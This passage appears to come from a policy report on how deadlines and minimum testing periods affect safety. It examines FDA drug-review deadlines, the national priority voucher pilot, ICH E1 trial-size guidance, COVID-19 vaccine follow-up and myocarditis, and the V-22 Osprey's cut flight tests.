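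Within months, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple of the FDA disputed the finding in a letter to the same journal. Cohen and colleagues cite the letter as evidence that the original results were not robust. Nardinelli and Lanthier examined the question again in a 2017 paper led by Andreas Schick, using the FDA's internal records on 219 new drugs. Manufacturers had withdrawn 11 of these drugs for safety reasons, and 30 had gained a boxed warning after approval. The timing of the approval did not predict either outcome. Schick and colleagues had better records than outsiders, but they also worked for the agency whose decisions they were assessing, and 11 withdrawals are too few to rule out a substantial effect.

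Confounding is also a problem, because reviewers may approve an easy application well before the deadline but use all the time they have on a drug with a worrying side effect. Drugs approved just before the deadline would then be more dangerous on average even if nobody had rushed. Approvals did not cluster at those points before 1992, so the deadlines did change the timing of decisions, but the clustering doesn't show that reviewers would have decided differently with another month.

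Carpenter and three other colleagues published a longer analysis in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2012. They again found that approvals spiked at the deadlines and that drugs approved just before them had more safety problems, this time counting safety alerts as well as withdrawals and severe warnings. They suggested that a team running out of time is likely to cut short consultations with outside advisers and negotiations over the label, which typically happen late in a review. This is plausible, and it fits the point that a review affects the instructions for a drug as well as the decision to approve it.

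### Year-ends and holidays

Drug approvals also rise before informal deadlines, such as the end of a month or year and some holidays. Cohen and colleagues examined 3,312 US approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. If approvals were spread evenly, about 8% would fall in December, but 15% of US approvals and 21% of the others did. Regulators also approved about 50% more drugs in the last ten or eleven days of a month than in either of the two ten-day periods before. US approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving and Asian ones in the week before Lunar New Year, but approvals did not rise before either holiday in countries that don't celebrate it.

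Formal targets can't easily explain this pattern, since they run from the date of each application and differ between countries. An annual quota would produce a surge in September, when the FDA's financial year ends. Cohen and colleagues think regulators want to finish pending work before a natural break.

They then counted reports of side effects in the US and the EU. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The European estimate was clearly statistically significant, while the American one narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold. The difference rose to about 40% in a US model that also adjusted for each drug's number of prescriptions. December drugs were no more novel than others in their chemistry or biological targets.

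Companies might also time their riskiest applications to fall due in December, when they expect a tired regulator. To test this, Cohen and colleagues used the application dates to work out when the FDA would have approved each US drug if it had kept to its target. Drugs actually approved in December had more side-effect reports than others, but drugs due in December did not. That makes deliberate timing by companies unlikely, though difficult drugs may still miss their original dates and get through in the year-end rush.

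Workload data give some support to the rushing explanation. In years when December's share of approvals was nine percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, drugs approved that December had about 10% more side-effect reports each in the US, with a similar increase in Europe.

The holiday results are less convincing. US drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving had about 2.4 times as many reports as others, a large difference to attribute to a few hurried days at the end of a months-long review. Lunar New Year should work as a check, because the FDA has no reason to hurry before it. Total reports were not significantly higher for US drugs approved in the week before Lunar New Year, but an appendix table shows that reports of deaths and of serious side effects were each significantly higher, by roughly two-thirds, which a rush at the FDA cannot explain.

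One likely reason for these odd results is that the analysis counts a drug once for every disease it treats, which turns the US approvals into more than 9,000 observations. The error margins account for similarities among drugs for the same disease, but not for repeated counts of the same drug. In a single week of the year, a few drugs that each treat many diseases could therefore produce a large and apparently significant difference. The December results are more trustworthy because they are based on far more drugs, but their error margins have the same flaw.

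Cohen and colleagues also estimate that rushed reviews cost 1,400 to 9,000 lives a year in the US and EU. The lower figure starts from 77 December approvals a year, each with about 1,200 side-effect reports, and attributes an extra 20% of reports to rushing. That adds about 18,500 reports, 7.6% of which would concern deaths. The calculation assumes that rushing explains the whole December difference and that the drug caused each reported death, although reports record only suspected side effects. On the other hand, doctors and patients leave many side effects unreported. The estimate also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, and Cohen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether quicker approval does more harm than good overall.

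### Fast reviews and last-minute reviews

Other researchers disagree about whether shorter reviews are worse in general. Ernst Berndt and colleagues reported in 2005 that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had not changed significantly after the 1992 Act. In 2008, Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang found no significant link between review time and reports of serious side effects. Mary Olson studied the same kind of reports and found more serious reactions to drugs that were reviewed faster.

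The withdrawal studies could hardly have settled whether faster reviews miss more safety problems. Suppose that 3% of drugs are eventually withdrawn and that faster reviews double this to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a researcher would need roughly 750 drugs reviewed under each system. The FDA approves perhaps 30 to 50 new active ingredients a year, so collecting that many would take 15 to 25 years under each system, and much else in medicine would change in that time. Side-effect reports are much more numerous, but they depend on how many people take a drug and how willing doctors are to report problems, so two careful analyses can more easily reach opposite conclusions.

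In a 2017 study in *JAMA*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues tracked 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA had approved from 2001 to 2010. The median follow-up was 11.7 years. About a third of the products, 71 in all, had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. Products approved close to their review deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events of other products (95% interval 1.2 to 3.1). But products that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had only 0.46 times the rate of the rest (0.24 to 0.87).

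If a short review were harmful in itself, the second result should have gone the other way. It probably reflects easy cases, since a drug with strong benefits and few side effects leaves reviewers little to debate. A review that ends because the reviewers have finished is different from one that ends because time has run out, even if both last six months. Studies that measure only the length of the review can't distinguish the two. However, hard cases could also explain the near-deadline result, so Downing and colleagues' figures do not show that deadlines caused the additional safety problems.

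Even a real increase in safety problems might be worth accepting. Tomas Philipson and colleagues, including Berndt, estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs under the Act had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at no more than about 56,000 years, based on the drugs submitted under the Act and later withdrawn for safety reasons. This limit errs on the high side by attributing all the harm from those drugs to the Act, but it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with worse labels than a slower review would have produced. On these estimates, that omitted harm would have to be considerable to outweigh the benefit. AI developers could make a similar case for releasing a useful model early, but they would need to estimate the harm from flaws that testers missed, and nobody has reliable figures for that.

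### Stopping and restarting the clock

Regulators and companies can meet a deadline without finishing the work. The FDA meets its review target by either approving the drug or sending the company a letter that lists the application's shortcomings. When the company replies, the FDA gets another two or six months, depending on how much new material the reply contains. The FDA can also extend the deadline by three months if the company sends major new data during a review.

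The European Medicines Agency has 120 days to read an application and send questions. The clock then stops while the company answers, generally for up to three months. After that, the agency has 90 more days for a regular application or 30 for a priority one. The official 210 days for a regular application can therefore take about 300 calendar days, the same length as the FDA's 10-month target.

| Review | Official target | Time the target leaves out |
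|---|---|---|
| FDA, standard | 10 months | 60-day filing check for new active ingredients |
| FDA, priority | 6 months | the same filing check |
| EU, regular | 210 days | up to about 3 months of waiting for answers |
| EU, priority | 150 days | the same waiting time |
| FDA, national priority voucher | 1 to 2 months | about 60 days of preparation and a short filing check |

These pauses also affect the research on speed. For example, the FDA might review a drug for 10 months and turn it down. The company then spends eight months on a reply, and the FDA approves the drug on the last day of a second, six-month review. A study that counts only the final round will record a quick, last-minute approval, although the reviewers had the drug for 16 months in total. A study that counts from the first application will record a slow review of 24 months. Both figures are correct, but neither measures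 how many hours anyone spent on the data.

Stopping the review clock is often sensible because reviewers who find a gap in the evidence can ask for more without choosing between approval and rejection. But it makes a regulator's record of meeting its targets a poor measure of how long applicants wait or how thoroughly reviewers examine their drugs.

### Reviews in one to two months

The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, announced in June 2025, sets a far shorter target of one to two months for reviewing selected drugs, under the same legal standards as any other drug. A company can qualify if its product serves one of five national priorities, which include responding to a health crisis, moving drug manufacturing to the US and making medicines more affordable.

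The one-to-two-month review is only part of the process. FDA's *FAQs Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* describes about 60 days of work before the formal submission, then a shortened check that the application is complete, and then the review. A drug that keeps to this schedule spends at least three to four months with the agency. Reviewers can also read parts of the application as they arrive, so the number of tester-hours may fall much less sharply than the length of the review period.

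Even so, agency staff were worried. *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the review of a weight-loss pill from Eli Lilly. The company wanted the FDA to do its usual 60-day completeness check in one week, and they agreed on two weeks. According to one person involved, important data on the drug's chemistry seemed to be missing, and a senior official told reviewers that they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The agency's drug center had also lost 20% of its staff in a year. With fewer reviewers, the FDA could not make up for the shorter reviews of voucher drugs as the 1992 Act had intended.

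In January 2026, Reuters found that the FDA had started at least seven voucher reviews and postponed four of the decisions. The agency delayed its decision on Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield, which was already on sale for an earlier stage of the disease, after reports of a seizure, a blood clot and a death. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called it "a very good sign" that the agency was willing to wait. A deadline does less harm if reviewers can miss it when they find something alarming. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the FDA has acknowledged that it may extend voucher reviews for incomplete, complex or scientifically uncertain applications.

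Tzield's later history shows that a longer review is not necessarily a more careful one. The FDA had planned to decide on a new use by November 21, 2025, but approved it almost seven months later, on June 12, 2026. An FDA memo records that the review team had considered the risks of infection, viral reactivation and cancer and still supported approval. Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the drug center, repeatedly overruled those scientists without documenting evidence for her decisions, according to BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg's role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026). At least some of the extra time therefore went into a dispute among officials.

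BioSpace's *Sanofi requests removal of Tzield from CNPV program after Høeg gets involved* shows that the label already warned of life-threatening viral reactivation before the final decision. The boxed warning about viral reactivation on the approved label (FDA, 2026) may therefore not be a benefit of the delay.

The scheme's first rejection also took longer than promised. The FDA spent four months reviewing bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder that makes sunlight painful. The main trial, with 75 patients, had met its goal, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher*, but that goal was a laboratory measurement and the agency wanted evidence that patients felt better. BioSpace's *Disc's FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner's Vouchers* reports that the FDA knew the goal was a laboratory measurement when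 it awarded the voucher. A longer review could not have supplied the missing evidence, which would have to come from patients.

Experienced regulators have objected to one short timetable for very different drugs. Richard Pazdur, a former head of the FDA's drug center, said that review times should differ between applications, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*. Peter Stein, who ran the agency's Office of New Drugs until 2025, called two months "an unreasonable expectation" at a conference covered by Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*. Another speaker, the editor Kate Rawson, saw more value in letting the agency read trial data as it comes in, which removes idle time between the end of a trial and the application without giving reviewers less time.

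By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the agency had quietly shelved the scheme and that career scientists were again setting the timetable for the nine drugs still in it. The health department disputes this and says the pilot continues. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that Brenner became the agency's acting head at the start of December. Perrone had reported that she earlier declined to sign approvals under the scheme because of doubts about its legality.

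It is too early to judge the approved drugs by their safety records. The FDA approved the first voucher drug only in December 2025, and in Downing and colleagues' study, half of the products that had a safety event had their first one more than four years after approval. If the 12 drugs were typical of the products in that study, about four would have a safety event over the next decade or so, but several are not typical. The first was a generic antibiotic and another was a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, so doctors already knew a good deal about both. Perrone also reports that FDA staff chose some of the early drugs because they would be quick to review. A good safety record for those drugs would therefore be weak evidence of what happens when reviewers have two months for a difficult one.

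## Minimum size and length of drug trials

Review deadlines limit how long a regulator spends reading the evidence. Other rules cover how many people should take a drug, and for how long, before it goes on sale. Regulators in the US, the EU and Japan agreed on the best known of these, a guideline called ICH E1, in October 1994. It is a useful example of a minimum evaluation period (a rule that a product must be tested for at least a set time) because regulators based the length of testing partly on when side effects tend to appear.

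### What ICH E1 recommends

FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) is the American edition of an international guideline. It covers drugs that people take for more than six months, continuously or on and off, for conditions that don't threaten their lives. Its recommendations, which are not legally binding, are that 300 to 600 people take the drug for six months and 100 for at least a year. It anticipates about 1,500 people in total, including those treated only briefly.

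The six-month figure rests on evidence that most side effects first occur, and are most frequent, in the first few months. A group of 300 to 600 people should be enough to show whether common side effects increase or decrease over time, and to reveal delayed ones that affect about 0.5% to 5% of patients. The guideline includes a one-year group of 100 people because a few serious side effects might start only after six months. It describes the choice of 100 as "to a large extent a judgement", since regulators knew too little about how side effects depend on the length of treatment.

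The third column below gives the rule-of-three upper limit on a side effect's rate when no one in the group has it. The last column gives the chance that a side effect affecting one patient in 1,000 would appear at least once in the group.

| People treated | Length of treatment | Highest rate not ruled out | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | any | 0.2% | 78% |
| 600 | 6 months | 0.5% | 45% |
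| 300 | 6 months | 1% | 26% |
| 100 | 1 year | 3% | 10% |

The guideline gives the 3% figure for the one-year group, and 0.5% is the bottom of its range for delayed side effects. These limits are loose. If a million people later took the drug for a year, finding no serious harm in 100 trial patients would be compatible with serious harm to 30,000 of them. The guideline states that trials are not expected to characterize side effects rarer than one in 1,000.

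The figures in the table also depend on doctors recognizing a single case as caused by the drug. That is reasonable to expect for a strange new symptom but not for a heart attack, which some patients would have had anyway. For problems like heart attacks, researchers have to compare treated and untreated groups, which takes far more people. According to *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013), a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to detect a drug that doubles the risk of a problem normally affecting one person in 1,000. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone appeared to raise the odds of a heart attack by 43%, from a starting rate of about 36 in 10,000. A trial would have needed about 30,000 people in each group to detect that increase.

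ICH E1 allows exceptions in both directions. It calls for larger or longer trials when animal studies or similar drugs suggest harm may develop late, or when regulators need to measure a specific rare danger. It also calls for more data when the benefit is small or uncertain, when only a few of the people treated will benefit (as with a preventive drug for healthy people), and when the drug might add to an already high rate of illness or death. Fewer patients may be enough if the disease is rare.

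A company can usually apply for approval with the six-month data and send the one-year data later. Regulators in the US and Japan want the later data before they approve the drug, while EU regulators can accept it afterwards. Part of the trial can therefore run while regulators review the application. For priority drugs, the US requires the one-year data with the application, presumably because their shorter review leaves less time to wait for it.

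### How many drugs meet the guideline

Duijnhoven and colleagues checked 84 drugs for long-term use that the EU approved from 2000 to 2010, excluding drugs for rare diseases. Of these, 82% met the six-month level, which they defined as at least 1,000 people treated in total and 300 treated for six months, and 80% met the one-year level.

In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis for 154 drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Only 54% met the six-month level and 73% the one-year level. They conclude that the share of drugs falling short has risen from 20% to 46%.

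Most of that rise probably comes from gaps in the records. Bouwman and colleagues had no usable six-month figure for 57 of the 154 drugs, in some cases because the EU's report gave only the combined treatment time of all patients, and they counted these drugs as falling short. At least 34 of the 57 had a one-year figure. Duijnhoven and colleagues had filled such gaps with the one-year figure, since everyone treated for a year has also been treated for six months, but Bouwman and colleagues do not mention doing this. Among drugs with a six-month figure, 88% met the level in the first period and about 85% in the second. For the one-year level, the shares were 91% and 86%. The drugs without figures may have done worse, but the data do not show a large drop in compliance.

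Of 101 drugs for long-term use in rare diseases approved from 2011 to 2023, however, only one clearly met the six-month level and seven the one-year level. The guideline permits this. These drugs now make up about 35% of new approvals, compared with 20% in the earlier period, which helps explain why the median number of people tested per new drug fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onward. The median for other drugs hardly changed between the two studies.

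The guideline may not affect most companies much. In the 2000–2010 data, half of the drugs with a six-month figure had been given to more than 1,000 people for that long, over three times the minimum. Duijnhoven and colleagues explain that companies choose the size of their trials mainly to prove that a drug works. There is also no direct evidence that larger trials led to fewer withdrawals. The six drugs in their sample that later lost or suspended their approval had been tested on slightly more people than the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Six cases are too few to settle the question, and companies may test riskier drugs on more people.

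Duijnhoven and colleagues think the long-term numbers are too low and suggest 1,000 to 1,500 people instead. If the one-year group were that large and no one in it had a given side effect, the true rate of that side effect could still be as high as 0.2% to 0.3%, compared with 3% at the current size. They concede that larger trials could delay new drugs, which most of the people involved would not accept.

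### Two months for the COVID-19 vaccines

In October 2020, the FDA set a minimum amount of testing for COVID-19 vaccines, which millions of healthy people would soon take. *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) recommended that the main trials follow participants for a median of at least two months after their last dose. A company could then seek emergency authorization, which is temporary and falls short of full approval. The FDA also expected data on well over 3,000 vaccinated people followed for at least one month.

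A median of two months means that at least half of the vaccinated participants have been followed for at least two months. Writing on behalf of the FDA's vaccine office, where they worked, Krause and Gruber (2020) explained in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that harms plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks, so two months leaves some time to notice and investigate them. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA center responsible for vaccines, gave examples of such harms in a talk covered by *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (Mezher, 2020). The examples included Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and inflammation of the spinal cord or blood vessels.

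The two months also helped show whether the vaccine's benefit lasted beyond the first few weeks. The body's first antibodies peak within two to four weeks of vaccination, so a shorter trial could have made brief protection look longer-lasting than it was.

Full approval of a vaccine generally requires at least six months of safety follow-up. Krause and Gruber accepted that the new technology in some of the vaccines was a reason to wait longer, but they thought the long record of earlier vaccines and the urgency of the pandemic justified two months. CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election* reported that the two-month requirement probably ruled out an authorization before the US election that November. Krause and Gruber took the six-week figure from an existing federal table of vaccine injuries, dated 2017.

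Pfizer's trial was much larger than the minimum, with 43,448 participants aged 16 or over, half of whom got the vaccine (FDA, 2020). By the cutoff in mid-November, only 43.9% of the vaccinated group, or about 9,500 people, had completed two months of follow-up, so the trial as a whole fell short of the required two-month median. The FDA applied the requirement to the roughly 38,000 people who had enrolled by October 9, because Pfizer had since added groups such as teenagers and people with HIV. If none of the 9,500 had a given side effect, its rate over those two months was probably below one in 3,200.

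Even a trial of this size left it unclear whether the vaccine could cause Bell's palsy, a weakness of the face. Four vaccinated people developed the condition between three and 48 days after a dose, and nobody in the placebo group did. The FDA would have expected about four cases without any vaccine, so it saw no clear sign of a causal link and recommended watching for more cases once the vaccine was in wide use.

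### A longer trial or a larger one

The FDA authorized the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020. Neither main trial had reported myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, and the first reports came from Israel in April 2021, according to *Clinical Presentation and Outcomes of Myocarditis Post mRNA Vaccination*. Oster, Shay and colleagues (2022), in *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, counted 1,626 cases by the end of August 2021 among 192 million vaccinated people. Boys aged 16 and 17 had the highest rate, with 106 cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine within a week, compared with an expected 1.3. Most patients under 30 went to hospital, and 87% of those with a known outcome had recovered from their initial symptoms when they left.

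A longer trial would not have caught this, because symptoms began a median of two days after the second dose, and within a week in 90% of cases. The table applies the average rate, about 8.5 cases per million vaccinated people, to trials of different sizes and lengths. The last two rows use the rate for boys aged 16 and 17.

| People vaccinated | Follow-up | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
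| 21,720 (Pfizer's trial) | 2 months | 17% |
| 21,720 | 1 year | about 17% |
| 43,440 | 2 months | 31% |
| 355,000 | 2 months | 95% |
| 53 aged 16 or 17 | 2 months | under 1% |
| 28,300 boys aged 16 or 17 | 2 months | 95% |

The 53 teenagers are the vaccinated 16- and 17-year-olds in the main safety group of Pfizer's trial. Even if all of them had been boys, the chance of a single case would have been about one in 180. These calculations are approximate because the rates come from voluntary reports by doctors and patients, and the true rates may have been higher. If they were twice as high, a trial would have needed half as many people.

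Longer follow-up could even have made the problem harder to see. Over a year, about 70 in every million boys of that age would develop myocarditis without any vaccine. An analyst who counted a whole year's cases would find about 106 from the vaccine and those 70 from other causes, whereas in the first week cases occur at about 80 times the usual rate.

*Myocarditis after COVID‐19 mRNA vaccination* lists other reactions that people reported once COVID-19 vaccines were in general use, including a rare combination of blood clots and low platelets, and Guillain-Barré syndrome. Marks had said the two months were meant to cover Guillain-Barré syndrome, but a trial can last long enough for a harm to appear and still be too small to include a case. By the rule of three, a trial needs about 300,000 vaccinated people to be likely to include a case of a harm that affects ten people in a million, however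 long it lasts.

Longer trials help when the harm appears late. Suppose a side effect affects one person in 1,000, always between four and eight months after treatment. A two-month trial would miss it even with a million participants, while an eight-month trial with 3,000 would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Picato, a skin gel that the EU approved in 2012, is probably a real example. Bouwman and colleagues report that 1,165 people had used it in trials, for at most three days each. The gel was later associated with a higher rate of skin cancer, and it left the market in 2020. Following ICH E1 would not have helped, because it counts time on the drug, and three days was the normal length of treatment. The trials would have needed to keep checking patients long after they stopped using the gel.

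Larger trials also delay a drug's release, which can do harm. Recruiting 28,000 teenage boys would have taken time, and more than 260,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by the end of November 2020. *COVID-19 Vaccination and the Rate of Immune and Autoimmune Adverse Events* cites an estimate of about 41 myocarditis cases per million second doses in males aged 12 to 29. A million vaccinations in the same group could prevent 560 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19. On those figures, holding the vaccine back until a trial could detect myocarditis would probably have done more harm than good.

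### What regulators get from a minimum

The drug guideline and the vaccine guidance both specify a number of people as well as a length of time, so we can calculate what a clean result rules out. Without the number of people, two months of follow-up would not rule out any particular risk. Marks also linked the two, saying that two months seemed reasonable "because of the size of these trials".

Regulators also based the minimum lengths on records of earlier drugs and vaccines. Those records can be a poor guide to a new kind of product, but they gave regulators a reason to choose two months over two weeks. Any minimum length for a product with no such record is closer to a guess.

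Regulators also planned for problems the trials would miss by requiring companies seeking emergency authorization to propose a way to track deaths, hospital admissions and other serious problems among the people they vaccinated. Marks said the two-month rule was "not perfect" and gave that as the reason for continued monitoring. ICH E1 describes a similar trade-off in Japan, which accepted as few as 500 patients because it required companies to keep monitoring for side effects after approval.

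Monitoring found myocarditis within months because the condition is rare in young men and began so soon after the injection. Duijnhoven and colleagues warn that such reports are poor at detecting common illnesses that take a long time to develop, since doctors have no reason to connect one more heart attack with a drug. The evidence against rosiglitazone came instead from a 2007 analysis that pooled many trials. Duijnhoven and colleagues also cite a review which found that US companies were often slow to start or finish the safety studies they owed after approval, if they did them at all. A regulator that accepts a shorter or smaller trial in exchange for later monitoring therefore needs the power to enforce that monitoring. The EU strengthened this power in a law adopted in 2010.

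## The V-22 aircraft and the Pentagon's operational test records

The US military tests new weapons in two stages. In developmental testing, contractors and military engineers check whether a design meets its specifications, usually under controlled conditions. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon much as they would in combat, so officials can learn whether it works for its eventual users.

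In 1983 Congress set up an independent office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to oversee operational testing. The military services run the tests, while DOT&E approves their plans, monitors the tests and reports the results to Congress. Its reports cover far more products than the Firefox studies did. They often record the stage at which a problem appeared, but seldom how long testing lasted. For the V-22 Osprey aircraft, auditors filled in some of that missing detail by documenting which tests its developers dropped to save time.

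### An aircraft that could roll over

The Osprey takes off like a helicopter, with its two rotors facing up, then tilts them forward and flies like an airplane. On April 8, 2000, during a night exercise at Marana, Arizona, one rolled over as it came in to land, killing all 19 Marines aboard. The exercise was part of the Osprey's operational testing, so developmental testing had missed the flaw, but the aircraft had not yet entered regular service.

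A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. If the aircraft sinks quickly with little forward speed, the rotor descends into its own downwash and loses lift, and adding power makes this worse. Any helicopter can enter this condition, called vortex ring state, and will then drop and may land hard. The Osprey's rotors are at the ends of its wings, so one can lose lift while the other keeps it, and the aircraft then rolls toward the side that lost lift.

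*Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter from Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes how managers had cut the relevant tests. The original plan for testing the aircraft's handling, including tests for vortex ring state, had 103 test conditions. Managers cut these to 49 to save money and catch up with the schedule, and test pilots flew only 33. The 16 they skipped were at 0, 40 and 80 knots with a heavily loaded aircraft.

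The pilots' manual warned against descending faster than 800 feet a minute at speeds below 40 knots. According to the Panel to Review the V-22 Program, which the Secretary of Defense appointed after the crash, test pilots had checked this limit with ten measurements below 40 knots. Seven were at descent rates above 800 feet a minute, and the fastest was 1,700. These measurements were enough to support the limit, and the Navy's aviation command decided not to test where the danger began or how the aircraft would behave there.

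The Osprey that crashed was descending at more than 2,000 feet a minute. In tests after the crash, pilots had entered full vortex ring state seven times by the following spring, at descent rates between 2,600 and 3,900 feet a minute. These tests increased the descent rate in steps of 500 feet a minute, so the earlier tests had stopped perhaps two steps short of finding the problem.

The operational tests had also become less demanding in ways that a count of test days would not show. The program obtained waivers from some test requirements, so testers could not fly the Osprey in icing conditions or try air combat maneuvers. A revised test plan in 1999 cut the critical questions about the aircraft's effectiveness from seven to four.

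### What the inquiries concluded

The military's legal investigation, completed in July 2000, named the fast descent at low forward speed as the primary cause of the crash and poor coordination by the lead aircraft's crew as a contributing factor. In a passage that GAO quotes, the Navy's operational testers wrote that "because of incomplete developmental testing" of fast descents, the manual did not do enough to warn pilots of the danger.

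The Panel to Review the V-22 Program agreed that testing had not fully defined the danger, but it also found mistakes that had little to do with testing time. A 1995 safety analysis had listed the loss of lift as potentially catastrophic without foreseeing that the aircraft would roll. The manual's warning was in the wrong section, under the name of a different problem. The engineer who wrote it had trained as an Army pilot, and the Army's meanings of "power settling" and "settling with power" are the reverse of the Navy's. Pilots had also experienced at least two large, unexpected rolls while flying in formation during the operational tests, but nobody filed hazard reports about them.

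More test flights would not have corrected the terminology, but a test pilot who had felt the Osprey roll over without warning would presumably have insisted on a clearer manual.

Program officials rejected the link altogether. They told Lewis, a reporter for *Flight International*, that the original plan covered every contingency and that, like any test plan, it changed as data came in. They also pointed out that the aircraft had been far outside its permitted limits. Their argument about the test plan deserves some weight, because after an accident people can easily pick out the one canceled test that seems to matter. GAO's letter does not give the descent rates in the canceled tests, so we cannot tell whether flying them would have revealed the roll.

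In 2016 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work reviewed the case and cleared the two pilots of sole blame. UPI's *Lawsuit seeks records regarding 2000 V-22 Osprey crash* quotes his letter, in which he said that deficiencies in the development, engineering and safety programs "likely contributed" to the crash, as did human factors. Work thought it impossible to name a single fatal factor. That seems right, so the crash is good evidence that the shortened program left a dangerous gap, but weaker evidence that the original program would have saved the 19 Marines.

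### What 104 hours of flying found

After the crash, the Navy ran the investigation it had earlier decided against. *Dispelling the Myth of the MV-22* (Gross, 2004) describes 62 flights totaling 104 hours. Gross was the government's flight test director and had an interest in defending the aircraft, but the paper includes unflattering results. The Osprey rolled without a command 12 times, eight to the right and four to the left, and the pilots could not predict the direction. The warning signs were less distinct than in a helicopter. Tilting the rotors forward for two seconds restored control if the aircraft was high enough. Engineers added a visual and spoken alarm that goes off when a pilot exceeds the descent limit.

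DOT&E's *V-22 Osprey*, from its report for 2004, notes that the dangerous conditions were close to those that engineers had predicted early in development. The new tests therefore revealed more about how the aircraft behaved in those conditions than about where they occurred. After the crash, investigators had suspected that steering close to the danger zone could trigger a roll, but the tests showed that a pilot's control inputs delayed it.

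The Osprey had flown about 2,800 hours in its development programs, according to Lewis. Pilots answered the question with an extra 104 hours, less than 4% as much, because they spent them on the right maneuver. But those hours took 14 months. Ordinary airspeed instruments are unreliable below 40 knots, so the team had to find and install a new sensor, and it approached the danger in small steps at high altitude. A developer could not have done the same work in a few weeks by hiring more pilots.

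A second crash, in December 2000, killed four more Marines and had a different cause. A hydraulic line failed, and when the pilot repeatedly reset the flight controls, a software defect made the aircraft uncontrollable. The defect had gone unnoticed in laboratories and in flight for more than four years. Another year of the same tests might well have missed it, because finding it required combining a hydraulic failure with repeated resets.

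DOT&E eventually judged the Osprey effective after more than 750 further hours of operational testing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Says V-22 Is OK*. Fatal accidents have continued, including one off Japan in November 2023 that killed eight people. GAO told Congress that the aircraft's persistent safety problems were partly due to its novel design.

### New problems and old ones

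DOT&E's annual reviews show how common late discoveries are across the military. The review for 2013, *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, counted 44 programs with significant problems that had disrupted operational tests or threatened to. In 12 of them, operational testers found problems that developmental testers should already have caught. In another ten, they ran into problems that developmental testers had found but nobody had fixed. The other 22 programs learned of their problems early enough to act. Six had postponed operational testing to make repairs, and 16 still had the chance to make them.

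The examples suggest that developmental tests often missed problems because they were too easy. One submarine sonar could barely detect ships where echoes were strong, but early tests took place in calmer conditions, and the Navy discovered the fault only hours before operational testing. Engineers did all the developmental testing of another sonar in one type of environment, so they did not learn how differently targets would look elsewhere, and more weeks of testing in the same waters would not have helped. In a third case, the Navy planned to fire a torpedo from a helicopter that could not apply the required settings, and learned this when helicopter crews, testers and torpedo developers discussed the plan.

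The 2014 edition of DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* counts individual problems. Of the 48 programs that had operational tests that year, 33 had at least one significant problem. The table leaves out cybersecurity. Effectiveness is whether the weapon does its job, and suitability includes whether it is reliable and troops can maintain it.

| Significant problems in 2014 operational tests | Effectiveness | Suitability | Total |
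|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | 19 | 23 | 42 |
| New, but discoverable earlier | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| New, and not discoverable earlier | 8 | 3 | 11 |

Nearly half of the new effectiveness problems could not have appeared earlier, generally because they only show up under realistic conditions. For new suitability problems, the share was a third.

Most of the 69 problems were already known when operational testing began. Of nine programs that went into their main or follow-on tests with known effectiveness problems, five had not identified fixes for them. Those programs lacked the time, money or willingness to make repairs. Only 16 of the problems, or 23%, were ones that better earlier testing might have revealed, and the review does not report how many of those needed longer tests rather than different ones.

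Cybersecurity is the clearest case of developers missing problems they could have found quickly. Over two years, operational testers found more than 400 vulnerabilities in 33 programs, and developers could have found and fixed about 90% of them earlier. Common examples were weak passwords and outdated software, which take little time to check for.

These counts depend on DOT&E's view of which problems were significant and which could have been found earlier, a judgment that is easier to make in hindsight. They also leave out problems that operational testers missed, so they don't measure how many flaws reached troops.

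### Delays and disputes

Program managers have long complained that testing delays their weapons. In response, DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* examined 115 programs that were at least six months late, some by many years. Most had more than one reason for the delay.

| Reason for delay | Programs, out of 115 |
|---|---|
| Performance problems found in testing | 87 |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
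| Manufacturing, software, integration or quality control | 61 |
| Very large cost overrun | 34 |
| Problems in running the tests | 26 |

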